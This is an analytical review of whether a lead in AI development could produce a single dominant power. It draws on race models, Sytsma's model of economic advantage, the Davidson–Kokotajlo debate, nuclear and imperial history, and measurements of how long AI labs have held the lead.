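| 60 days | 10% | 75% | 50% |
| 120 days | 33% | 50% | 0% |
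| 180 days | 67% | 25% | 0% |
| 240 days | 90% | 0% | 0% |

At the higher level of enmity, halving the lag from 120 to 60 days reduces the chance of a unipolar outcome by 23 percentage points but raises the risk of disaster by 25 points. At the lower level, there is no such trade-off until the lag falls below 120 days. Reducing enmity between developers would therefore allow a shorter lag between them without making them reckless.

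The two models also make conflicting assumptions about what happens to the loser. *Racing to the Precipice* has a single winner. But if the second developer would probably remain an independent power, it loses less by coming second and has less reason to take risks. A simple way to represent this is to multiply enmity by the chance of a unipolar outcome. With a 60-day lag, enmity falls from 1 to about 0.1. The leader's lead of 0.25 is then more than enough for complete safety, and the double effect disappears. This happens only if the developers believe that second place is tolerable. If they wrongly expect the winner to take everything, they could run all the risks of a winner-take-all race even though the outcome would have been multipolar anyway. A large commercial prize for finishing first would also keep them racing.

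A larger gap between rivals reduces risk when hostility is low but increases it when hostility is high, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of an earlier version of *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022). The paper studies when countries deploy technologies before learning how to make them safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower isn't very capable, the follower doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. But a desperate follower may use it anyway because it has little to lose.

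The size of the gap between leader and follower also affects whether they can make a deal. In *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, Stafford and Trager (2022) examine a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When technological leadership is very valuable, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap is within a certain range.

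How the lag shrinks also matters. If a follower catches up through its own efforts, each side can still pull ahead by cutting corners. In Gan's model, if every lab published all its capability findings immediately, the lag would be zero, but no lab could get ahead. Each lab would also bear the full danger added by its own research, because its discoveries would advance everyone, and the labs would slow down to the pace of the common rule. Real sharing is much less complete, because labs publish late, keep some findings to themselves, and may not want foreign rivals to have the rest.

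Shortening the defence time makes a multipolar outcome more likely without reducing the lag. If followers could put a working defence in place almost immediately, the chance of a unipolar outcome in the 120-day example would fall from 33% to about 19%, and the leader would still have 120 days in which to be careful. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest developing tools before AGI arrives that automatically find and repair security flaws. These tools would also help people defend their computers against a misaligned AI, whether or not it had any rivals.

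## Economic models of whether an early lead lasts

A leader might come to dominate its rivals without attacking them, by outgrowing them until they are too small to matter, whereas the models of attack and defence assume that it has to disable them. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models how one of two rival economic blocs could outgrow the other in this way.

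Sytsma defines a bloc as having a decisive economic advantage when economic feedbacks keep widening its lead and the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time. A bloc that is only 10% richer than its rival may therefore have the advantage, and one with ten times its rival's income lacks it if the gap is closing. Sytsma leaves open whether economic dominance would turn into political or military power.

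### Four gaps and the feedbacks among them

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour in any task and stays under its operators' control. His model tracks four gaps between the leader and the follower: the quality of their technology, how widely they deploy AI, their AI hardware, and their ordinary capital. He measures each gap as the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so zero means parity and 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. The income gap is 0.3 times the capital gap plus 0.7 times the sum of the technology and deployment gaps.

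A lead in one area helps the leader in others. Better technology leads to wider deployment, with a strength of ρ. Wider deployment produces experience and data that improve the technology, with a strength of β. Higher income pays for more hardware, with a strength of μ. But followers copy the technology, adopt it later and build their own data centres. The terms λx and λz are the rates at which the technology and deployment gaps change on their own, and are negative if the gaps close. At λx = −0.14, for example, a technology gap halves every five years.

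When hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial head start has ended, two equations govern the race:

rate of change of the technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

rate of change of the deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap

If both λ terms are negative, the lead reinforces itself when

βρ > λxλz.

Suppose λx = −0.15, λz = −0.2 and ρ = 0.2. A technology gap of 1 then sustains a deployment gap of 0.2/0.2 = 1. If β is 0.1, that deployment gap sustains a technology gap of only 0.1/0.15 = 0.67, so the lead shrinks (βρ = 0.02 < λxλz = 0.03). If β is 0.2, the same deployment gap sustains a technology gap of 1.33, so the lead grows (βρ = 0.04 > 0.03). Sytsma calls this feedback between technology and deployment the "development flywheel".

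Crossing the threshold doesn't have to be dramatic. In these two examples, a leader with twice the follower's income would have about 1.4 times as much after 20 years if β is 0.1, and a little over three times as much if β is 0.2. (This assumes that the technology and deployment gaps have already settled into their long-run proportions.)

If λx is positive, recursive self-improvement widens a technology lead no matter how weak the flywheel is. Sytsma treats this as an intelligence explosion.

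Slow investment only delays the full effect of a productivity lead. If a leader suddenly becomes twice as productive, its income is at first about 1.6 times the follower's, then rises to twice the follower's once it has built the additional factories and machines. The delay gives the follower some time to catch up, but it can't stabilise the race if the technology gap keeps growing.

### Reinvesting in hardware

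One might expect a shortage of chips or electricity to help the follower, because the leader can't deploy AI it has no hardware to run. In the model, a hardware limit applies once the leader's deployment lead exceeds its hardware lead. Better technology then no longer leads to wider deployment, and ρ drops out of the condition. But the leader can spend its higher income on hardware, which allows more deployment, better technology and still higher income. If investment adjusts quickly and λx is negative, this loop sustains itself when

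βμ > λx(λh + μ),

where λh is the rate at which the hardware gap changes on its own.

With λx at −0.15, β at 0.2 and λh at −0.1, the lead grows if μ is above about 0.043. On Sytsma's scale for μ, that means spending roughly an extra 4.3% of national output on AI infrastructure each year. He estimates that the world spent a few tenths of a percent of its output on cloud infrastructure in 2025. If hardware leads fade three times as fast, the threshold rises to about 13%, which is above the 10% he takes as the upper limit of a wartime mobilisation.

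Hardware limits can therefore shrink a lead that would otherwise reinforce itself. In Sytsma's "stable gap" scenario, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4, μ is 0.05 and all three λ terms are −0.15. The lead would easily reinforce itself with plentiful hardware (0.08 > 0.0225) but would shrink if hardware were scarce (0.01 < 0.015).

The hardware route doesn't require the leader to have the best AI models. In a shorter summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma points out that China's capacity to build infrastructure and deploy technology at scale could give it an advantage even if it didn't lead at the frontier. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek appeared to match American models at a fraction of the cost, which narrowed the gap in capability but not necessarily the gaps in deployment or hardware.

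### What 4,000 simulated races can and cannot show

Nobody has measured most of the quantities in the model, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, drawing each uncertain value at random from a range in which every value was equally likely. The leader got a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months in technology, deployment and hardware, after which this outside help faded. For each length of head start, he ran one set with fast investment and one with slow investment.

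He then counted how many leaders had reached 100 times the follower's income after 20 years. A leader that started level with the follower would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster each year to get that far ahead. If it then spent a tenth of its output on hardware, it would invest ten times the follower's entire output every year.

| Head start | Investment | Lead shrinks | Lead grows, but stays below 100-fold | Lead reaches 100-fold |
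|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |
| Average of all eight sets | | 21.1% | 28.3% | 50.6% |

A longer head start makes an extreme lead more common but hardly changes how often the lead shrinks, because the feedbacks in the equations alone determine whether a gap eventually grows or closes. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, by contrast, a few months of lag can determine the outcome.

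About half the simulated leaders reached a hundredfold advantage, but that share depends on the ranges Sytsma chose, so it isn't an estimate of a real leader's chances. The range for λx matters most, running from −0.30 to 0.50. Five-eighths of that range is positive, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had an intelligence explosion built in, and all of those runs diverge.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λx. Another 80 reached it by reinvesting in hardware, and two through the flywheel. Roughly 78% of the runs with an explosion reached the threshold, compared with about 5% of those without one. If Sytsma had drawn only negative values of λx, the headline figure would have been about 5% instead of 51%.

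The upper limit for λx comes from an estimate by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson that automating AI research could make software progress three to six times as fast. Sytsma uses a factor of four and assumes that half of software progress improves technology in general, and that a quarter of the additional speed remains an advantage over the follower. With software currently improving at a logarithmic rate of 1.4 a year, this gives 0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4, or about 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.5. If only a tenth of the additional speed remained an advantage, the limit would be about 0.2.

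The model also misapplies this number. It is the rate at which the leader pulls ahead, but the model multiplies it by the existing gap, so the leader pulls ahead faster the further ahead it already is. At a constant 0.5 a year, a leader that began twice as capable would be about 300 times as capable after ten years. With λx at 0.5, the ratio would have 45 digits, even without any other feedback. Sytsma says that his linear equations are an approximation, and that the gap would stop growing at a large but finite size if followers caught up faster as they fell further behind.

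Sytsma counts a run as a decisive economic advantage whenever the gap is on a diverging path, as it was in 79% of runs. But in the diverging runs where the gap stayed below a hundredfold, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. A lead that size would hardly make the world unipolar, and two decades is plenty of time for the feedbacks to change.

More surprisingly, the flywheel almost never produced a hundredfold gap by itself in the runs without an explosion, even though most of them satisfied the flywheel condition because β and ρ could each be as high as 1. Hardware usually limited deployment before the gap grew that large. Reinvestment sometimes overcame those limits, which supports Sytsma's claim that dominance doesn't strictly require an intelligence explosion, but dominance without one was rare even with his generous parameter ranges.

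### When the follower tries to slow the leader

Sytsma reran the races that had reached a hundredfold gap, but let the follower intervene when the leader became five times as rich. He tested two policies. "Full-stack denial" combines tight controls on advanced chips with limits on supply chains and new infrastructure. "Ecosystem containment" uses standards, procurement rules and restricted access to platforms to keep the leader's AI out of other countries. The table gives the share of races in which each policy prevented a hundredfold gap within the 20 years.

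| Policy and type of race | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial, with an intelligence explosion | 3.0% | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| Denial, without one | 30.1% | 67.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, with an intelligence explosion | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Containment, without one | 9.6% | 14.5% | 19.3% |

Denial fails against an explosion largely because of how Sytsma defined denial. Even the strong version lowers λx by only 0.06, and λx can be as high as 0.5, so the leader's technology usually keeps improving itself. A policy that stopped the leader from automating its research might work much better. Sytsma also assumes that a follower with a fifth of the leader's income could impose such controls.

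Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. With an intelligence explosion, strong denial prevents a hundredfold gap in about a quarter of cases if it begins early, and its success rate falls quickly as the gap widens. Without an explosion, the evidence is less clear, because at a fivefold gap strong denial works three times as often as weak denial and loses little by starting somewhat later. These figures also come from only about 80 runs. For a follower, the safest reading is that delay is harmful if AI is already improving itself quickly, and that force can make up for some delay if it isn't.

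### How a small lead could become 99% of the world economy

Tom Davidson raises the same possibility with a different argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he calls speculative and tentative. Countries' economies today grow roughly exponentially, so their relative sizes stay fixed if their growth rates match. After AGI, growth might become superexponential, meaning the growth rate keeps rising.

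Today a country can invest its output in machines but can't manufacture workers. With AGI and capable robots, it could turn output into labour, which would produce more output to invest in still more labour. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

He illustrates the idea with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's initial output, t is time and k sets the overall speed. A country's growth rate at any moment is k times its current output, so a larger economy grows faster. Suppose one country starts with 60% of world output and grows at 3% a year, while everyone else together starts with 40% and grows at 2%. There is no trade or copying between them.

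| Year | Leader's output | Others' output | Leader's growth rate | Leader's share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 3% | 60% |
| 10 | 86 | 50 | 4.3% | 63% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 7.5% | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 30% | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 300% | 98% |

The formula gives infinite output shortly after year 33, so it must fail before then, but the leader can dominate without infinite output. If no economy can grow faster than 30% a year (doubling about every 2.3 years), the leader reaches that limit in year 30 and the others almost 17 years later. By then the leader produces more than 99% of world output, and its share stays there if they all continue to grow at 30%.

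### Trade and self-sufficiency

Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else, because the other countries can trade with one another. The United States, for example, produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off, the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and grow faster than it did.

The United States might come to produce most of the world's output through its lead in AI. Davidson notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable gain would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half. China could also reach a majority if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required a large industrial build-out.

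But no country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on companies in many countries, including the Dutch firm ASML, which makes the machines that print them. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. The leader would still have more than half of total output, and if its economy doubled every year, it would return to its earlier output in about 19 months. It could also reduce its dependence gradually, or use the threat of ending trade to negotiate terms that kept it ahead.

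A bloc that outgrew the rest of the world might then divide. If 51 of 100 equal economies left the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Members who expected this might prefer not to form the bloc. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a national government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

### Copying, and whether anyone would prevent it

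The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that followers can copy the leader. They can adopt inventions without paying for all the failed experiments behind them, as Japan and China did while growing faster than the United States. To prevent this, a leader would have to stop spies and hackers, and also keep its own companies from selling products that others could take apart. Even announcing that a technique works gives competitors a clue.

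American AI companies would have strong reasons to sell abroad, because AGI would give the United States plentiful mental labour while most of the world's factories, machines and manual workers are elsewhere. In Davidson's example, American AI systems direct German workers in German factories to build advanced robots, which then build the next generation of robots in Germany. If several American AI companies compete for the work, German firms may keep most of the profit.

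The leading country could ban such sales, but the ban would make it poorer in the short run and exclude friendly democracies. Davidson thinks it would probably do so only if a small group seized power and wanted to dominate, or if a bloc wanted to leave its ideological rivals behind. Export controls on AI chips are already a step toward the second scenario. He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could outgrow the rest of the world if it made a determined effort to prevent copying, but he doesn't know whether it would make that effort.

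### Space, and a single company

A leader could also claim resources that nobody owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would control almost all the available energy. But a country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the energy in space, unless the first to arrive could take nearly all of it.

Even dividing the solar system's resources in proportion to economic output could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country reaches 90% of world output because its technology is far ahead. Once its technology stops improving, other countries can copy it and catch up. But if the country claims 90% of the solar system's resources before they do, their economies could remain much smaller even after they match its technology.

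Davidson thinks a single company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world, though he finds it surprisingly plausible. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, perhaps gained by automating AI research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's computing power. It would also need factories and robots. He estimates the world's productive physical capital at $400 trillion, far more than a company could buy. A company that began with $1 trillion would have $512 trillion after nine months if that amount doubled every month, but only about $1.7 trillion if it doubled once a year.

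He originally estimated a doubling time of about a year just after AGI. He later added that the company's AI software might already have improved rapidly, which would make faster doubling more plausible. A company would be better coordinated than a country and could avoid sales that helped its competitors, but its government would have obvious reasons to step in.

### Kokotajlo's objection

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose AI forecasts include the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks Davidson underestimates the leader's chances. In comments on the LessWrong version of the essay, *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, he argued that people copy technology at human speed. If the leader's AIs made progress 100 times as fast as humans do, a competitor that took six months to study a new product would be behind by 50 years of progress at the human rate. Leaks would also stop, because AIs would replace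 the people who know the secrets.

Kokotajlo (2019) had earlier made a related argument, using historical analogies to suggest that one project might gain a decisive advantage even without a sudden jump in capability. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* addresses the counterexample of the Industrial Revolution, in which nobody gained such an advantage. It argues that spies then had decades to steal ideas from a whole economy, while a company developing AI could hoard its ideas for the few months or years that mattered.

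Davidson replied that AI would make copying faster too. In the converging example for Sytsma's condition, βρ = 0.02 and λxλz = 0.03. If all four rates rise tenfold, these products become 2 and 3, so the lead still shrinks. If learning and deployment speed up tenfold while followers copy at the old pace, the products become 2 and 0.03, and the lead grows rapidly. Faster progress therefore favours the leader only if it speeds up invention more than imitation.

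Kokotajlo accepted that followers with equally good AI could copy almost as fast as the leader invented, but he was thinking of followers whose AI was six months behind during an intelligence explosion. Davidson agreed that such a gap could be enormous, perhaps equivalent to the leader having 1,000 times as many researchers, all thinking four times as fast. Copying might well be too slow in that case. But he expected the followers to get nearly equal AI once software progress slowed. They would still have time to catch up if rebuilding the physical economy took many more years.

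So the disagreement became about how fast factories and robots could multiply. Davidson agreed that a leader could outgrow the world if it controlled more than half of all useful physical capital before the others caught up. The table shows how quickly the leader's capital would have to double to reach half of the total, assuming everyone else's stayed constant.

| Leader's initial share of physical capital | Doubling time needed with a six-month lead | Doubling time needed with a two-year lead |
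|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.8 months | 15 months |
| 5% | 6 weeks | 5.7 months |
| A company with $1 trillion, against $400 trillion | 3 weeks | 2.8 months |

If capital doubled once a year, a six-month lead would raise a country's share only from 25% to 32%. Davidson said it was hard to know whether capital could double in under three months so soon after the software explosion. Kokotajlo expected the software and industrial explosions to overlap. He put the chance that superintelligent AIs could build nanotechnology within three months at between 5% and 50%. He thought even a small country could then outgrow the world if nobody attacked or blockaded it. His example was Israel, but he conceded that the United States would probably catch up quickly because it had over ten times as much computing power.

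Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagreed about who would receive the profits. Davidson thought that ASML and the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC could demand a large share, because they could wait six months and work with the second-placed developer instead. He also thought that governments could tax factories on their own soil. Kokotajlo replied that the leader could buy ASML, bribe its staff, steal its data or hire its suppliers. He compared foreign-owned robot factories to the railways and mines that European colonisers built in Africa and India, which did not make the colonies equal to the colonisers.

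These replies assume that the leader has no close competitor, since ASML's bargaining power comes from having other buyers. They also involve hacking and bribery, which go beyond peaceful trade and could provoke the intervention that Davidson deliberately left out of his argument. If the leading AI company needed partners such as ASML and TSMC, Davidson saw no reason why the winners would all be in one country unless that country's government restricted trade to keep foreigners out.

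## Historical evidence from empires, great powers and nuclear weapons

Davidson and Kokotajlo had to guess how long followers would take to copy a leader's AI. The equivalent delay is known for nuclear weapons, perhaps the most powerful technology one country has ever had to itself. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949, so the American monopoly lasted just over four years.

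### Why the nuclear monopoly didn't become domination

For most of that time, the United States had very few bombs. Sandboxx's *Could America have taken over the world after WWII?* notes that the country had used all its finished bombs on Japan by the end of August 1945, although the core of another was on its way. The stockpile grew to only nine in 1946 and 13 in 1947, then to 50 in 1948 and about 170 in 1949. According to the nuclear history blog Restricted Data, the first systematic estimate of how many bombs the country should have was made in early September 1945, when it had almost none.

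The Soviet army was another obstacle. In *Unrest Assured*, the political scientist Monteiro doesn't count these years as unipolar, because the Soviet Union had unquestioned superiority in conventional forces across Europe and Asia. A few dozen American bombs could have wrecked Soviet cities without stopping Soviet troops from marching west, so the United States had no decisive strategic advantage.

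American leaders considered a preventive war against the Soviet Union after 1945, and the historian Gentile describes the idea as widespread. It clashed with a strong American ideal of never striking first, so leaders who favoured it were often cryptic. It's hard to tell whether this ideal or the shortage of bombs did more to prevent an attack, since either might have been enough. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019), a study of American nuclear strategy, urges humility about such explanations, partly because moral views make it hard to separate scholarship from advocacy. A future AI power might have ample means to attack, in which case only its motives would restrain it.

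The United States also offered to give up its monopoly. In 1946 it proposed that an international authority take control of all dangerous atomic activity, after which the United States would dispose of its own bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and the talks failed. Each government feared that the other would break its promise once it gained an advantage, which is the second of Fearon's obstacles to a bargain.

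### Spies and parallel programmes

Within days of Britain's secret 1941 decision to begin research on an atomic bomb, an informant in the British civil service told Soviet spies about it, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*. A review of the historian David Holloway's work in The New York Review of Books recounts that a Soviet physicist noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics and rightly concluded that the Americans had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet project.

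Later leaks were more technical. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old working on the American project, gave the Soviets information about the plutonium bomb in 1944. The first Soviet bomb closely resembled that design (Babel, *The first nuclear bomb of the USSR was a copy*). Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet scientists, wrote that espionage let them bypass many laborious phases of the work. In Holloway's view, it saved them months or even years (Carnegie Corporation, 1995). History Revealed's *Klaus Fuchs* conservatively estimates that the physicist Fuchs alone saved them two years.

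If the spies saved the Soviet Union two years, the American monopoly would otherwise have lasted until 1951, when the United States had more than 400 bombs. Espionage ended the monopoly just as the arsenal was becoming large. But other countries would have ended it anyway. Soviet scientists tested a bomb of their own design in 1951, and Britain tested one in 1952 after the Americans had stopped sharing their research. To stay the only nuclear power, the United States would have had to stop its allies as well as its enemies from building bombs.

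The United States kept a large lead in warheads after its nuclear monopoly ended. In 1960 it had more than ten times as many as the Soviet Union, but it still couldn't dictate to Moscow, because even a few Soviet bombs that survived an American attack could have destroyed American cities. A weaker power can therefore remain a pole without catching up, as long as it can retaliate.

Nuclear history is weaker evidence for the safety of AI parity than African Futures and Innovation's *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* (2026) suggests. The paper argues that nuclear weapons were used only while one country had a monopoly, and that parity then made treaties possible. It concludes that the narrow gap between American and Chinese AI is good for the same reason. However, the United States used the bomb only in August 1945, at the end of a world war, and then held its monopoly for four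 years without using it again. It was still far ahead during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, so fear of retaliation must have restrained both sides before they reached parity. AI rivals would get the same protection only if each could credibly threaten to retaliate.

### Britain's industrial lead

Britain's lead in the Industrial Revolution lasted much longer. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated how industrialised each country was per person, on a scale where Britain in 1900 scores 100.

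| Year | Britain | Germany | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 16 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| 1860 | 64 | 15 | 21 | 4 |
| 1900 | 100 | 52 | 69 | 3 |
| 1913 | 115 | 85 | 126 | 3 |

Britain tried to keep its industrial methods to itself by banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting machinery exports until 1843, but workers left anyway and took their knowledge with them. Even so, Germany was further behind Britain in 1860 than in 1800, and took another half-century to come close. Britain was nearly three times as industrialised as China in 1800 and almost 40 times as industrialised in 1913.

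Countries that followed Britain into industrialisation needed capital, coal, trained workers and a government able to protect their industries, as well as knowledge of how a steam engine works. Britain forced China to open its ports and ruled India, but it never dominated Germany or the United States. Power was divided among several great powers, yet hundreds of millions of people still lived under foreign rule. Several AI powers could likewise keep one another in check while leaving most countries with little say.

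### Do rivals stop a would-be conqueror?

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought that the balance of power tends to restore itself. No authority stands above states to protect them, so each must look after its own security. *Balancing and the balance of power, part 1* (2005), a Duck of Minerva blog post on his theory, explains that a state threatened by a stronger one can either build up its own forces or join an alliance. European history fits the theory well, since coalitions defeated Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler.

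Older history fits balance-of-power theory badly. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collects eight studies of premodern and non-European systems, including ancient India, the Middle East under Assyria and the rise of Rome. One state repeatedly came to dominate. In China, the state of Qin had conquered all its rivals by 221 BC.

Kaufman and colleagues trace failed resistance partly to problems that a coalition of AIs would also face. Threatened states leave resistance to one another, and the conqueror buys some of them off. Leaders often can't tell which neighbour is the real danger, and an alliance against the old threat may help a new one rise. A conqueror can also bribe officials inside the states that oppose it.

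*Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* argues that when one power in a three-power system suddenly declines, the other two race to prey on it. It examines three such systems, including the Three Kingdoms of third-century China and China's division in the sixth century. In both Chinese cases, a single state eventually reunified the country.

Europe may have avoided domination by one state partly because its system kept expanding. Russia and later the United States entered from the edges and helped defeat whichever state was close to dominating the centre. A contest among AI powers that already spans the planet would have no newcomers to help defeat the leader.

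Premodern history is a reason to doubt that a multipolar order will maintain itself. But premodern conquests took generations, and the conquered states had no nuclear weapons. Rivals that could absorb one another's territory and population came under one ruler far more readily than nuclear states have, so the offence-defence balance probably matters more than any general historical tendency toward unification.

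### One great power, two or several?

Scholars of international relations use "unipolar" more loosely than people who write about AI. For Monteiro, a unipolar world has a single great power but also many independent states, some of which can deter it. He counts Russia, China and even North Korea among those that can. If a pole is any power that no other can overrule, the world after 1990 was multipolar. American primacy is therefore evidence about a world with one clear leader, and we can learn little from it about a singleton.

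Waltz considered two great powers the most stable number because they have fewer opportunities to fight or misjudge one another. Two powers form one pair that could go to war, while five form ten. *Assumption Testing* (2023), a review of the debate by the Stimson Center, a think tank, describes some counterarguments. Karl Deutsch and David Singer argued that arms races are less likely to end in war when there are several powers. Dale Copeland argued that states in such a world are warier of starting wars they might lose.

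Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that a world with one great power is safer still. He reasoned that no other state could hope to defeat the United States, so none would fight it for world leadership. The United States could also settle quarrels among other states, because whichever side it joined would win. He thought the main threat to this order was that the United States might withdraw from world affairs.

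Monteiro agrees that great powers can't fight each other when only one exists, but he expects other wars. During the Cold War, a small state in a dispute with one superpower could look to the other for protection. Under unipolarity it has no protector. Unsure what the leading power intends, it may seek better weapons or test how much change that power will tolerate, and either can provoke an attack. If the leading power instead withdraws from world affairs, the remaining states may fight among themselves.

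He supports this with figures from the Correlates of War project, a database of wars since 1816. He counts up to eight great powers before 1946, two from 1946 to 1989, and one from 1990 to 2011. Each year that one state spends as a great power counts as one "great power year".

| | Multipolar, 1816–1945 | Bipolar, 1946–1989 | Unipolar, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
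| Share of them spent at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Such wars per great power year | 4.2% | 3.4% | 18.2% |

Wohlforth (2012), in *Review of Unrest Assured*, praised the theory but called the 59% a convoluted way of saying "Iraq and Afghanistan". Without those two wars, the figure would be 9%. He also pointed out that both wars soon turned into counterinsurgencies, which a theory about incentives between states doesn't readily explain. By nearly every other measure, including the number of wars and a person's chance of dying in one, he considered the period the most peaceful since the modern state system began.

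Monteiro's result also depends on his choice of unit. Dividing by great power years makes multipolar periods look calmer, because a war involving one power is averaged over all the powers at peace. Per calendar year, the same data give a war involving a great power about every four years under multipolarity, every 15 under bipolarity and every five or six under unipolarity. Unipolarity then looks slightly better than multipolarity instead of four times worse. His measure describes how often a typical great power fights, but the number of wars and deaths matters more for the world as a whole.

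The number of interstate wars fell after the Cold War. Mueller (2021), in *War is on the Rocks*, counted only four in 30 years that killed at least 1,000 people a year in battle. Two of them began with American invasions. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine came the year after he wrote. Civil wars became more common over the same decades, according to the Stimson Center.

Nilsson (2021), in *The Magnitude of Warfare Revisited*, analysed how long interstate wars lasted from 1816 to 1992. He used a hazards model, which estimates how likely a war is to end at each point, given that it has lasted so far. Using five measures of polarity, he found initial support for the claim that wars last longer on average when there are more poles. His data end just after American primacy begins, so they mostly compare periods with two great powers to periods with several.

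Scholars disagree even about how many poles the world had at a given time. The Stimson Center notes that three analyses classified the world of 1919 in three different ways, one of them as unipolar. The number of poles also may not be the main cause of war. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) reports Ted Hopf's comparison of Europe in 1495–1521 and 1521–59. Polarity changed between these periods, but wars remained about as frequent. Hopf argued that this was because attacking had become neither easier nor harder.

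Nuclear weapons make the comparison harder still. Both world wars began in multipolar systems without them, while the Cold War rivals had them almost from the start. The long absence of another world war may be due more to nuclear weapons than to the number of powers, or it may be luck. In Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller put the historical average at one or two very large wars a century. If they happen at random at a constant average rate of two a century, there is about a 20% chance of going 80 years without one. Braumoeller wanted another 70 to 75 years of data before concluding that the risk had fallen.

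### Competing states in Europe, one empire in China

People who fear that unipolar rule would bring stagnation often compare Europe with China. Historians such as Eric Jones, in *The European Miracle* (1981), and Walter Scheidel, in *Escape from Rome* (2019), attribute much of Europe's later growth to its division into competing states. A ruler who suppressed a useful invention risked falling behind his neighbours, and thinkers in trouble at home could move abroad. Columbus failed to persuade the king of Portugal to pay for his voyage, so he went to Spain. When China's imperial court ended its great voyages in the 1430s, there was no rival court to continue them.

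The argument is plausible, but division can't have been sufficient. Europe had been divided for more than a thousand years before it industrialised, and India was divided for much of its history but did not industrialise first. China under the Song dynasty was among the most inventive societies in the world, though defenders of the theory can reply that the Song had powerful northern rivals. Kenneth Pomeranz, in *The Great Divergence* (2000), puts more weight on Britain's accessible coal and the resources that Europe took from the Americas. Joel Mokyr thinks political division worked only because European scholars belonged to a single intellectual community, in which a book banned in Paris could be printed in Amsterdam and read across Europe.

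Geography also makes cause and effect harder to separate. China's long exposure to attack from the steppe gave it more reason to unite, and may have affected its economy in other ways. Institutions differed too. Industrialisation began in Britain, where parliament limited the crown, so the division of power within the country may have mattered as much as the number of states around it.

The link between unity and tyranny is weaker. Qin was notoriously harsh, but it developed its methods of conscription and control while competing with other states, and used them to defeat those states. European rivalry helped produce parliaments in some countries and absolute monarchies in others. Competing European powers also ran the Atlantic slave trade, and their wars repeatedly devastated the continent. A unified empire could spare its people much of that fighting, at least while it held together. Rivalry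 seems to reward whatever makes a state stronger, which only sometimes includes freedom.

### How far the record reaches

There are very few cases to study. There has been one nuclear monopoly and one period of global American primacy. The Stimson Center observes that surprisingly few systems in history weren't multipolar, and no multipolar system of the older kind has yet existed in the nuclear age. Using annual data adds little, because the 44 years of the Cold War are closer to one observation than to 44.

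No past leader could copy its workforce, either. American nuclear weapons couldn't design better weapons or build factories, and a Roman governor took decades to raise and train. Kaufman and colleagues find that empires grow larger and more stable when their rulers learn to govern better and send messages faster, and that a new method of administration can change a whole system quickly. Distance, rebellion and a shortage of capable officials limited earlier conquerors. These would limit a leader with millions of obedient AI administrators much less, although rivals could use similar systems to resist.

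No state has held a singleton's power. Rome had the Parthian Empire on its border, and the United States in 1945 faced the Soviet army. Historical empires may therefore be a poor guide to how a government would behave if it had no foreign rivals and did not need its people's labour.

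## Measurements of how close the leading AI developers are

No past power closely resembled an AI developer, but researchers can use public records to measure today's developers. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines models' scores on many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4 scored about 126 on it in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025.

### Who leads, and for how long

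OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead then changed hands 17 times by June 2026. The median lead in that period lasted about seven weeks, and the longest, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

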